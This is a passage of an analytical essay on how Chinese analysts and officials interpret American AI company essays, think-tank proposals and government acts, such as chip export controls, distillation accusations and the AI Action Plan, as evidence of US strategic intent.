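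The newsletter GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* gives a more detailed commercial explanation. Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. DeepSeek's R1 had just shown that such a model could be cheap, while Anthropic's prices were among the highest in the industry. According to the newsletter, Amodei had to belittle R1 before launching his own model. Yet it also takes his hostility seriously, describing his essay as a "declaration of war" and professing shock that he would openly call for a unipolar world.

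The newsletter's writer also misread Amodei, accusing him of using a rumour about smuggled chips to argue that DeepSeek could not have trained its V3 model for $6 million. Amodei says in a footnote that he takes the $6 million figure at face value, and he disputes only the comparison with American costs. Readers who have already decided that a speaker is dishonest may be more likely to make such mistakes.

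These reactions come from a small and unrepresentative group. Engineers and investors in the Chinese industry stood to lose from the restrictions Amodei wanted, and one person selected the chat messages that became public.

### Readings of the distillation accusation

Distillation means training a weaker AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, but a competitor can also use it to copy abilities that cost another company a great deal to develop. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude by generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 1% to DeepSeek, the most famous of the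 three.

Anthropic warned that foreign laboratories could pass the copied abilities, without its safeguards, to military and intelligence services. It also presented its findings as another reason to restrict chip exports, because distillation on this scale requires advanced chips.

The Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr called the post a lobbying document, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, which translates and summarises Chinese commentary. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude, and 36Kr thought the company was invoking the Chinese threat to win the dispute. A column on the news site Guancha compared Anthropic to a thief crying "thief", since the company had trained its own models on internet material without permission.

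Calling the document lobbying is fair, because Anthropic openly asked policymakers to act, but that doesn't make its accusation false. Just Security treats the copying as established and reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee. OpenAI has the same commercial interest as Anthropic, so its complaint only partly corroborates the claim.

The argument from timing is weaker. GenAI Assembling linked Amodei's DeepSeek essay to a coming model, 36Kr linked the distillation post to a contract dispute, and Yao and Guo linked the June 2026 essay to a share sale. But a company growing as fast as Anthropic is nearly always launching a product, raising money or negotiating with someone, so critics could find a commercial reason for almost any publication date.

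A second Guancha column, Xinzhi Observatory, rejected the purely commercial reading. It argued that Amodei worries about anyone having powerful AI, which would explain why he both accused the Chinese laboratories and refused to give the American military a free hand. A company that cared only about contracts would probably have given the Pentagon what it wanted. The refusal is therefore evidence that Amodei believes at least some of what he writes, but it reveals little about the government's plans except that they differ from his.

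Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the most developed economic argument. It puts the cost of one training run for a leading American model at billions of dollars or more. If a rival can use distillation to get similar abilities for far less, that spending hurts the company's returns, and the company has good reason to ask the government for protection.

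In June Anthropic made the same accusation against the Chinese technology group Alibaba. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" and protect its monopoly. Tian worked in the Chinese AI industry, so analysts should discount his remark for the same reason they discount Anthropic's.

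### From copying to national power

Some Chinese writers also attribute companies' broader claims about power to commercial motives. Anthropic writes in *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations, and that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. In *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, an article for the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, Liang and Hu (2026) write that the paper is closer to a public relations or lobbying document than to independent research.

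Liang and Hu believe that Anthropic wants to make Chinese companies look like imitators, get Washington to hold them back, and win customers abroad with the government's help. They add that Anthropic's models can cost dozens of times as much to use as DeepSeek's, which gives the company reason to fear cheap competition. They also cite Anthropic's job advertisements for geopolitical analysts, one of which offered up to $295,000 a year.

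Tang and Hu (2026) made the same point more briefly in the same newspaper ten days earlier, in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*. Hu Dingkun co-wrote both pieces, so they are closer to one Chinese reading than to two independent ones.

Neither article discusses whether AI would bring military superiority, or whether the American government wants AI for that purpose. Yao and Guo come closer, noting that Amodei's June essay proposes banning fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use, which would leave the United States free to use them against other countries. They suspect that he limited the ban this way to repair relations with the Trump administration.

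If Yao and Guo are right, the essay is some evidence of what the government wants. People who sell to a government learn what it wants to hear, so their pitch can reflect its preferences even when they believe none of it. This evidence is not very reliable, because Amodei may have misjudged the administration or may simply think that domestic use is the greater danger.

Chinese scholars have also criticised inflated forecasts. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, quotes the computer scientist Mei Hong as saying that people exaggerate AI's isolated successes and then promise too much. It also quotes Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI, as calling the field exciting on the surface and chaotic in substance. Both were mainly criticising hype in China. Their remarks could lead a Chinese official to doubt an American forecast of AGI, but they are irrelevant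 to what Washington would do with AGI if it got it.

### Disbelieving the seller and fearing the product

Chinese reactions to Claude Mythos Preview show that a reader can distrust a company's motives and still believe its claims. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and said it was so good at finding weaknesses in software that only selected organisations could use it. In ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, the technology outlet Founder Park imagines Amodei collecting "protection money" from companies that want to be safe. Another commentator saw the restricted release partly as a way to set a higher price for the most capable models. Yet few Chinese observers openly doubted that Mythos could do what Anthropic claimed.

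*Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that by June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese cybersecurity company 360, was calling Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave in American hands alone. Zhou would profit if China spent more on cybersecurity, so his warning is partly a sales pitch too. But officials seem to share the worry. NDTV Profit's *China Is Getting More Anxious About Mythos Before Trump Meets Xi*, from August, cites anonymous people familiar with the matter who said that officials in Beijing saw such models as potential offensive weapons. These sources spoke shortly before a summit at which China had reasons to appear concerned.

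Outsiders can partly check a claim that a model finds software flaws by examining the flaws, but nobody can yet check a claim that superintelligence would win a war. An executive who writes about the government's aims is describing someone else's intentions. The commercial motive should therefore cast the least doubt on claims about what a product can do today and the most on claims about what the American state intends.

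Doubts about how quickly AI can change armed forces can reassure a rival more than doubts about a company's motives. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes Anthropic's claim that a government could deploy new AI abilities within weeks. His research found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. He accepts that AI could spread faster, especially if it speeds up its own development. A Chinese planner who agreed with Ding would have less to fear from an American lead, even if Washington did want dominance. A planner who agreed only with 36Kr's criticism of Anthropic would trust the company less but could fear the United States just as much.

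An analyst who dismisses an essay entirely keeps his earlier opinion. If he already thought it 80% likely that the United States seeks dominance, his estimate stays at 80% after he dismisses Amodei's essay as salesmanship.

The state can also adopt a claim that began as salesmanship. Two months after Anthropic's February accusation, the White House issued a memorandum against the distillation of American models by foreign companies. The Fudan University article on distillation traces the policy partly to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, so officials may have been interested in the issue before Anthropic made its accusation. On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency and two other security agencies issued a joint warning that named six Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

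China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day. According to Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, its spokesperson said that Washington was binding the interests of individual companies and capital to national security, and called the warning further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". The ministry treated the commercial motive as part of its case against the American state, whereas a rival that saw company rhetoric as salesmanship would treat that motive as a reason to ignore what the companies say. However, the spokesperson was responding to a government document, and accused Washington of seeking control over technology and computing power, a lesser charge than seeking military dominance.

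## The view that private proposals preview state policy

The White House took up Anthropic's complaint about distillation within two months. A Chinese official who had dismissed the complaint as lobbying might have been right about the company's motive but unprepared for the government's response. A cautious rival could therefore decide to read private proposals as early drafts of policy, regardless of who would profit from them.

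Ideas move into government along with people and money. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, funded CSET and RAND and helped pay for a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation, since renamed, is also Transformer's main funder, as the site discloses. The Trump administration drew people and money from elsewhere. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and several other companies each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

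A rival that waits for the official text may have no time to respond. In 2022 Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, then its most powerful AI chip, and American officials wanted to restrict sales before Chinese companies could buy it, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). They issued the rule on 7 October. Its limits on chipmaking equipment took effect that day, those on Americans working at certain Chinese chip factories five days later, and those on chips after two weeks. Anyone in Beijing who read American think-tank papers could have had more than three years' notice of part of the rule.

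### How the chip controls came about

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they sell certain goods abroad. Jason Matheny (2019), then director of CSET, advised the Commerce Department to apply them to the machines that make AI chips but not to the chips themselves. American, Japanese and Dutch companies made more than 90% of the world's chipmaking equipment, which was hard to copy and too big and fragile to smuggle. Chips were easier to replace. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying processors for a Chinese supercomputer, China designed its own, and the supercomputer became the fastest in the world.

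CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* calls chips "not yet a promising target", because China would respond to a ban by building more chip factories unless it had already lost access to chipmaking equipment. This wording left open a ban on chips after equipment had been restricted.

Saif Khan, also at CSET, kept the same distinction in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2021). He wanted the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chipmaking equipment so that it would continue to depend on imported chips. They could then refuse chips for purposes such as military AI or nuclear weapons design, while broadly permitting sales for peaceful commercial use. He also listed controls on cloud computing, which lets customers use distant chips over the internet.

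The first Trump administration was already restricting Chinese access to American technology before these papers appeared. In 2019 it limited sales to the Chinese company Huawei, with little effect. In 2020 it used the "foreign direct product rule", which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology, to stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei. Chris McGuire, who led research for the congressional commission on AI that Eric Schmidt chaired, told The Wire China that the administration had demonstrated the tools for cutting China off. The think tanks were therefore partly learning from the government, and an analyst who read only their papers would overestimate their influence on policy.

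Several people who wrote these proposals then joined the Biden administration. By 2021 Khan, Matheny, McGuire and two more CSET researchers, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, were working in the National Security Council and the White House science office. They had instructions as early as the transition to begin work on equipment controls. Former officials describe Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. Matheny left for RAND in 2022, two years before Amodei borrowed the phrase "entente strategy" from a RAND draft.

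The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, announced the result in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rule covered advanced chipmaking equipment, as CSET had proposed. Officials would normally refuse licences to supply Chinese-owned factories making the most advanced types of chip. But the rule also restricted the chips themselves, for commercial as well as military buyers. Washington acted before Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to join, although Khan had advised against acting alone where other suppliers existed.

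Doug O'Laughlin of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis called the ban on AI chips one of the biggest surprises. A Chinese company that took the CSET papers literally would have rightly stocked up on chipmaking machines but mistakenly felt little urgency about buying Nvidia's chips.

Better warnings came closer to the date. In August, officials privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell two of its leading chips to China, and the restriction became public on 1 September. On 16 September the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Private proposals gave readers much earlier warning than Sullivan's speech did, but less reason to expect a ban on chips.

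The papers were more useful as a guide to the policy's purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the policy by citing China's use of chips in weapons, military planning and surveillance. Khan had written openly about keeping China dependent and using that dependence as leverage. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, Chhabra said nuclear modelling and weapons design were the easiest uses for people to understand, but language model development had been a big focus. He accepted that export controls would hardly affect the small number of chips that weapons designers need.

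Chhabra's account gives some support to Transformer's claim that fear of a rival reaching AGI first partly drove the policy. The official announcement does not support Transformer's other claim, that the October 2022 rule restricted China's access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The announcement lists chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. Controls on AI models came in January 2025, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*.

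### What changed after 2022

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule by designing slightly weaker chips for China, which it could sell legally until the Commerce Department closed the loophole a year later. During that year, a Chinese buyer who had waited for the official text lost less than American officials had intended. The Biden administration kept tightening the controls, and in January 2025 it issued the "AI diffusion" rule, which regulated AI chip sales worldwide. Nvidia publicly criticized the rule as a "regulatory morass".

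Nvidia had more success under Trump. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, posted in May 2025 that the diffusion rule must go, and five days later the Commerce Department said it was dropping the rule. Trump also closed the National Security Council directorate that had helped design the controls. In August he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China in return for 15% of the revenue. He called the chip "obsolete", which two analysts told The Wire China resembled Nvidia's private talking points.

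In December 2025 Trump said he would approve sales of the more powerful H200. "This decision is nuts," Sullivan told the New York Times, as quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. The Bureau of Industry and Security formalized the change in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which has officials review applications for certain chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of each product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to American users, exclude military uses, and require buyers to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

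This is closer to Khan's 2021 proposal than the rule he helped write in 2022 is. By 2022 his views, or at least his circumstances, had changed. When Trump suggested in 2025 that Nvidia might sell China a weakened version of its next chip, Khan said unlimited sales would amount to cancelling the policy.

Policy tightened again in November 2026. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes a new rule that requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Khan's idea of controlling cloud computing had taken almost six years to become a rule. The rule also covers all shipments of such chips to five more countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia* lists them as Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. She cites an estimate by the American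 think tank Institute for Progress that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

That autumn, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau was closing one route to American chips while speeding up another. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

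By September 2025, Chhabra had joined Anthropic and was still arguing for strong chip controls and defending Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible". His views were a good guide to government policy in 2021 because he was about to help decide it, but in 2025 they gave Beijing evidence of what Anthropic wanted from an administration that was selling chips to China.

### Adopted and rejected proposals

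The table lists twelve proposals by companies, think tanks and private authors, and what became of them by late November 2026.

| Proposal | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny China advanced chipmaking equipment | Matheny, Khan | Adopted in 2022 and tightened since |
| Control large purchases of cloud computing | Khan | Adopted in November 2026 |
| Build data centres faster | OpenAI | Adopted in July 2025, with an order on permits |
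| Use more AI in government | OpenAI | Adopted in the AI Action Plan |
| Drop the AI diffusion rule | Nvidia | Enforcement abandoned in May 2025; formal repeal in November 2026 |
| Permit chip sales to China for peaceful commercial use | Khan | Rejected in 2022, partly adopted in 2026 |
| Sell China more powerful chips | Nvidia | Partly adopted; the newer Blackwell chips remain off limits |
| Maintain or tighten chip controls | Anthropic | Reversed for the H200, adopted for remote access |
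| Ease copyright limits on AI training | OpenAI | No recommendation in the AI Action Plan |
| Ban all sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China | American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* | Rejected |
| Keep the best battlefield AI under exclusive American and allied control | Karp and Zamiska | No such programme announced |
| Let rival states inspect each other's AI projects | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not adopted |

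Five of the twelve proposals became policy, three did so partly or for a time, and four did not. A foreign analyst could therefore report a hit rate from 42% to 67%, depending on how he scores the partial cases. The rate also depends on when he counts. Among Khan's three proposals in the table, he would have counted one success at the end of 2022, and two successes and a partial one by November 2026.

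None of these figures should guide a prediction about the next essay, because the listed proposals are ones people still talk about, and people mostly talk about proposals that succeeded or caused a fight. Suppose think tanks and companies make 100 proposals and the government adopts ten. If analysts remember eight of the ten successes and only nine of the 90 failures, they will conclude from those 17 cases that nearly half of all proposals become policy, when the true figure is one in ten. To avoid this, an analyst would have to record every proposal when it appeared and check after a fixed period which ones had become policy.

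Even an honest count of proposals would include companies asking for opposite things. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, while Anthropic wanted fewer sold there. Whatever Washington decided, one company's proposal would later seem to have predicted it. Unless an analyst can say beforehand which company will win, the proposals show only that chip exports are in dispute.

Appointments can help a reader judge which proposals preview policy. A reader in Beijing could see in early 2021 that Khan and Matheny, who had written the CSET papers, were moving into the White House, and in 2025 that Sacks and Krishnan, who came from technology investing, had influence with the president. An essay should count for more as a preview after its author, or someone who shares its argument, gains a post with influence over the matter. This test would still have missed the 2022 chip ban, because Khan and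 Matheny went further in office than they had in their papers.

Analysts can also easily pick the wrong sentence from a text. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, told a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2025 that America must "dominate" by building and deploying AI. He then called for a narrow dialogue with China about superintelligence, and possibly a treaty. Analysts would quote different parts of this testimony depending on whether they were looking for a hostile plan or an opening for talks.

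The table contains little about military dominance. Most of the proposals that succeeded concerned trade, construction and purchasing. The two that bear most directly on who controls the strongest military AI both failed, though two cases are far too few to establish a success rate. Chip controls serve a military purpose, but a government that only feared China's army might have adopted them as readily as one that wanted to dominate it. After leaving the government, Dean Ball, a lead writer of the Action Plan, told The Wire China that the controls are about economic competition and dismissed the idea that they are about the Chinese military as "a nice lie".

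Preparing for a proposal can make sense even if such proposals rarely become policy. Suppose stockpiling chips costs a Chinese company 10 million yuan, and a ban would cost it 100 million if it had no stockpile. Stockpiling pays if the chance of a ban is above 10%, so the company can act on a proposal that it expects to fail. Its purchases would show that it takes the risk of a ban seriously, but American observers should not infer that it believes Washington seeks dominance. Likewise, Beijing's analysts should not treat a proposal as strong evidence of Washington's intent just because it is worth preparing for.

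### Who holds the preview view

The clearest statements of this view come from Americans. The law firm MassPoint PLLC suggested in *Export Controls, Artificial Intelligence and Semiconductors* that the recommendations of Schmidt's commission might show how the Commerce Department would control AI exports. Lawyers read policy proposals this way to help clients plan their sales.

Other Western writers predict that rivals will take American talk of a race seriously. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Transformer, calls the race for decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, is closer to Chinese opinion than most, but he wrote *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* for Washington. In it, he attributes the loudest talk of decisive advantage to AI laboratories and investors with commercial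 interests. Writers who warn that Beijing is listening usually want Americans to change what they say or do. Their warnings may be right, but they are not evidence of what Chinese analysts think.

Chinese sources come close to saying that private proposals preview state policy, but do not say so outright. The writer at GenAI Assembling who called Amodei's DeepSeek essay a "declaration of war" treated it as more than advertising, but did not claim that the government would carry it out. Singh reports that an anonymous source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers there worry about an American ban on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Worrying before any rule exists is consistent with the preview view. However, American policymakers had also discussed restrictions, so the developers' concern need not have come from private essays.

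At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan's opening words about global dominance made life hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there, relayed the remark to Transformer. The participant was reacting to a newly published official document.

No Chinese or Russian analyst quoted so far argues outright that private American proposals preview state policy. This is weak evidence of how common the belief is, because a government that used American think-tank papers as an early warning would put its conclusions in internal reports and gain nothing by publishing them.

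### Whether Chinese analysts project their own system

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of joining civilian and military technology so that advances in one serve the other. Under the projection hypothesis, an analyst who works within that system might assume that American companies also serve their state, and so read an executive's essay on military strategy as an officially approved government plan.

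Americans read Chinese companies this way. CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* explains that the 2022 controls cover all of China because military-civil fusion has obscured companies' links to the armed forces and resellers had been getting chips to the military. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that Chinese technology companies essentially stopped resisting the security services after Alibaba founder Jack Ma disappeared from public view. If he is right, younger Chinese analysts have seldom seen a large Chinese company defy the state over security.

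Patell and Guest quote research on military researchers who counted Google DeepMind's abilities as American state power. This is the best evidence that Chinese readers apply the same logic to America, but the military researchers may have meant only that the Pentagon could buy or borrow what Google DeepMind had built. An American officer could make the same claim, so it need not be a sign of projection.

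A careful Chinese analyst could conclude from American facts alone, without thinking of military-civil fusion, that American companies and the state are close. Transformer reports that Palantir has won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI received a $249 million contract in 2022. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, also advises Palantir's head.

Much Chinese commentary also contradicts the hypothesis. 36Kr and the Guancha columnists described Anthropic as a company with its own interests that had quarrelled with the Pentagon. In its reply on distillation, the Commerce Ministry described an American state captured by business, whereas under China's military-civil fusion the state directs business. If the ministry's officials are interpreting America through a theory, it looks more like Marxism than their own industrial policy.

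Nvidia would be a good test of this view, because it publicly attacked one administration's chip policy and lobbied the next to let it sell to China. A Chinese analyst who believed that American companies take orders from the state would have to explain this as a ruse, perhaps an official plan to keep China dependent on American chips. Beijing has made Chinese companies get approval before they buy the H200, and Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary suggesting that none had been sold. That caution is consistent with suspicion of a ruse, but equally with a wish to protect Chinese chipmakers, or with the lesson of the Huawei sanctions, which Chhabra thinks taught Beijing that relying on American technology was a bad bet.

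## The view that official documents and government acts count most

Analysts who take this view judge American intent by the government's orders, budgets, deployments and export controls. They use essays only to explain why American officials talk the way they do. A Chinese analyst who distrusts company essays and has seen think-tank proposals come to nothing can still study these government acts.

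On this view, official documents and government acts count most because they carry authority and are costly. A new weapon takes years of funding and training before any unit can use it. Export controls cost American companies sales, so a government that didn't care about China's progress in AI would be unlikely to impose them. But rivals can't tell from acts alone, including the chip controls, whether a government fears China or wants to dominate it.

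Qi Haotian, a political scientist at Peking University, comes close to stating this view. He writes that senior American officers have tried to signal restraint over military AI, and that China has repeatedly denied wanting an arms race. But he says neither country is willing to look weak, and each often takes the other's new deployments as pressure to spend as much or more. His essay appears in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a Tsinghua University collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026).

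### What leaders and intelligence services relied on

History supports this view only in part. In *Knowing the Adversary*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied what governments used to judge a rival's intentions in three cases: the Carter administration's view of the Soviet Union as relations soured in the late 1970s, the Reagan administration's view of it as the Cold War ended, and Britain's view of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. For a companion article, *In the Eye of the Beholder*, she drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and on interviews with former officials.

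Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers judge a rival's intentions. Under the "behaviour thesis", they watch costly acts other than arms-building, such as withdrawal from a foreign war. Under the "capabilities thesis", they watch the rival's weapons, especially large changes in their number. Her own "selective attention thesis" predicts that leaders will rely on what they already believe and on vivid impressions, above all from meeting the other side's leaders. It expects intelligence services to watch weapons, because they have spent years learning to count them.

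The cases strongly supported selective attention but gave mixed support to the other two explanations. Leaders paid less attention to costly acts than the main theories of international politics predict. They also often ignored their own experts' evaluations, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A* with Yarhi-Milo.

The view that acts count most may describe China's analysts better than its leaders. Yarhi-Milo expected leaders to neglect dry evidence, such as a rival's doctrinal manuals, even when it is very reliable. The Pentagon's AI strategy is that kind of document. Amodei's essay, with its picture of a war between humans and mice, is much more memorable, so a leader may remember it even though his analysts ranked it last. A personal meeting would probably leave a stronger impression than either document, and Xi Jinping met Trump in Beijing in May 2026.

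Yarhi-Milo also found reason to doubt that leaders update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. A leader who is sure of a rival's hostility may explain away even an act of restraint that involves sacrifice, calling it deception or a way to save money. Suppose American officials cancelled a military AI programme, and the correct likelihood ratio for that news was 20 to 80. A fair reader who had been 80% sure of American hostility would now be 50% sure. A suspicious leader who started at the same 80% would use a ratio of 1 and stay there.

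Her findings apply only loosely to China. She studied American and British observers who were judging governments far more secretive than the American one. Chinese analysts have the opposite problem, because the American government publishes more than anyone can read. Intelligence officers who are used to counting weapons also have less to count in AI. They might count chips, data centres and drones instead, but the Chinese archives that would show whether they do are closed.

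Yarhi-Milo excluded public statements that leaders would be punished for at home if they backed down, and the risk of that punishment is what might make a presidential plan credible. She also didn't try to establish whether the observers were right, so the fact that intelligence services watched weapons doesn't show that weapons are the best evidence of intent.

### What Chinese military writers cited

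*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, provides more direct evidence about China. The researchers searched the country's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. They read all 140 articles they found, which were published between 1988 and 2022 and total more than 800,000 Chinese characters. They also used software to find which words appeared most often and which appeared together. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics who worked for Chinese military institutes, universities and companies.

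Ninety of the 140 articles mention the United States, and its name appears more often than those of all other countries combined. The most common phrases around it include "the US publishes" and "the US proposes", as one would expect from people who read many official documents. One typical sentence lists a Pentagon strategy, a White House research plan, a roadmap for unmanned systems and projects such as autonomous aerial refuelling.

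Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy in late 2014. Many Chinese writers thought its purpose was to use AI to strengthen American conventional forces or to preserve their advantage over China and Russia. Wang Li, of the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, thought the United States and other military powers wanted to widen the gap with potential opponents, and urged China to catch up. This is close to reading an official strategy as a bid for military superiority. But Wang worked for a company that would gain from more military spending on electronics, so Wang's article deserves some of the skepticism that Chinese readers apply to Anthropic.

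In October 2016 the White House published two reports on AI, which many Chinese strategists took as signals that Washington meant to make AI a national strategy. Nine months later China issued its own national AI plan, and foreign analysts noticed similarities to the American reports, from the main objectives to detailed recommendations. The Lancaster researchers call this emulation, although they note that some Chinese AI initiatives began before 2016. China's planners evidently thought the American reports worth copying, but they could have thought so without considering the reports hostile.

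The search terms favoured articles by enthusiasts, and few of the 140 were as cautious as one by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that hasty adoption of AI could bring confusion and disorder to the Chinese military. The researchers used only openly published articles, which don't state the military's official position. Their sample ends in 2022, before Aschenbrenner and Amodei published the essays discussed earlier, so the absence of those essays can't show that Chinese officers consider them unimportant.

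### Products that alarmed Beijing

In early 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Se-dol. The result shocked Chinese defence specialists and the public, and it was one of the events that most alarmed these writers, although it was neither a document nor a government act. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo worked and how armed forces could use the same methods. Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, argued elsewhere that a country that fell behind in military AI might never catch up, because a war might not leave it time.

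ChatGPT had a similar effect. Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that the chatbot's success made China anxious about losing ground to the United States and about threats to its ideology and regime. The Chinese government responded by regulating generative AI at home while developing its own. DeepSeek's success then made the United States anxious, and the race intensified.

ChatGPT raised fears for the Communist Party's rule without any American announcing a hostile aim. It was evidence of what an American company could build, which is hard to fake, but little evidence of what the American government wanted. Nor was the fear about military dominance, since a chatbot that discusses politics freely would worry the Party even if the Pentagon had no use for it.

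A rival can therefore react strongly to a private company's product while ignoring every essay by a private author. This makes it hard to infer Chinese beliefs about American intent from Chinese spending on AI, because the spending may be a response to the product alone.

### Lu Chuanying's history of American AGI strategy

The Tsinghua collection shows how Chinese scholars use official texts when they write at length. The university's Center for International Security and Strategy published it in June 2026, in Chinese and English. Since 2019, the centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with Brookings, an American think tank. The contributors want those contacts to continue, so they have reason to write politely about Washington.

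In Xiao and colleagues' collection, Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, writes about how the two countries are pursuing AGI. He reconstructs American strategy entirely from government documents, starting with a 2016 White House report, then an executive order and a research plan from Trump's first term. He goes on to a January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, the AI Action Plan and related orders of July 2025, and the Genesis Mission order of November 2025.

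Lu calls the American approach a "model-centric path", in which the government plans, pays for basic research and regulates safety, while a few large companies build ever more capable models and hope to set the world's standards. He contrasts this with China's effort to spread AI through its economy, and considers both paths rational. He doesn't accuse the United States of seeking military dominance.

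None of the five essays mentions Aschenbrenner or Amodei. Lu names two prominent industry figures, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, but only because they disagree about whether large models can lead to AGI. He looks to the government for evidence of American intentions.

Lu still makes mistakes, such as writing that the United States began systematically laying the groundwork for AGI in 2016 with the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. That report is mainly about narrow AI, which handles specific tasks such as translation or driving. It distinguishes this from "General AI", or AGI, and endorses the view of private-sector experts that AGI was at least decades away. The council also concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

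Lu seems to have read the ambitions of the 2020s into an earlier document. The council did favour research on longer-term capabilities, and Lu could argue that funding research helps to prepare for AGI whatever officials expect, but that preparation would be an effect of American policy, not its aim. Chinese strategists who read the 2016 reports soon after they appeared saw a national AI strategy in them, which was closer to the text.

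Lu is also wrong about Stargate, a private venture to build data centres for OpenAI. He writes that the January 2025 infrastructure order used Stargate as its cornerstone. President Biden signed that order on 14 January, in his last week in office, and Trump announced Stargate a week later alongside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, as Fortune (2025) reported. Biden's officials may have heard of the project earlier, since the companies said that construction was already under way in Texas, but Biden is very unlikely to have based his policy on it before it was announced.

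OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that intends to invest $500 billion over four years. Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. SoftBank took responsibility for finances and OpenAI for operations.

Lu makes a smaller error about July 2025, counting the AI Action Plan as one of four executive orders. Trump signed three orders, and the plan is a set of recommendations. The Chinese edition, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, contains the same claims, so these errors didn't come from the translation.

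All three mistakes make the American state look more purposeful than it was. Lu describes a report on narrow AI as preparation for AGI, treats a private company as part of a presidential order, and presents recommendations as commands. A history that covers nine years in one paragraph tends to give this impression, because it joins scattered decisions into a single plan.

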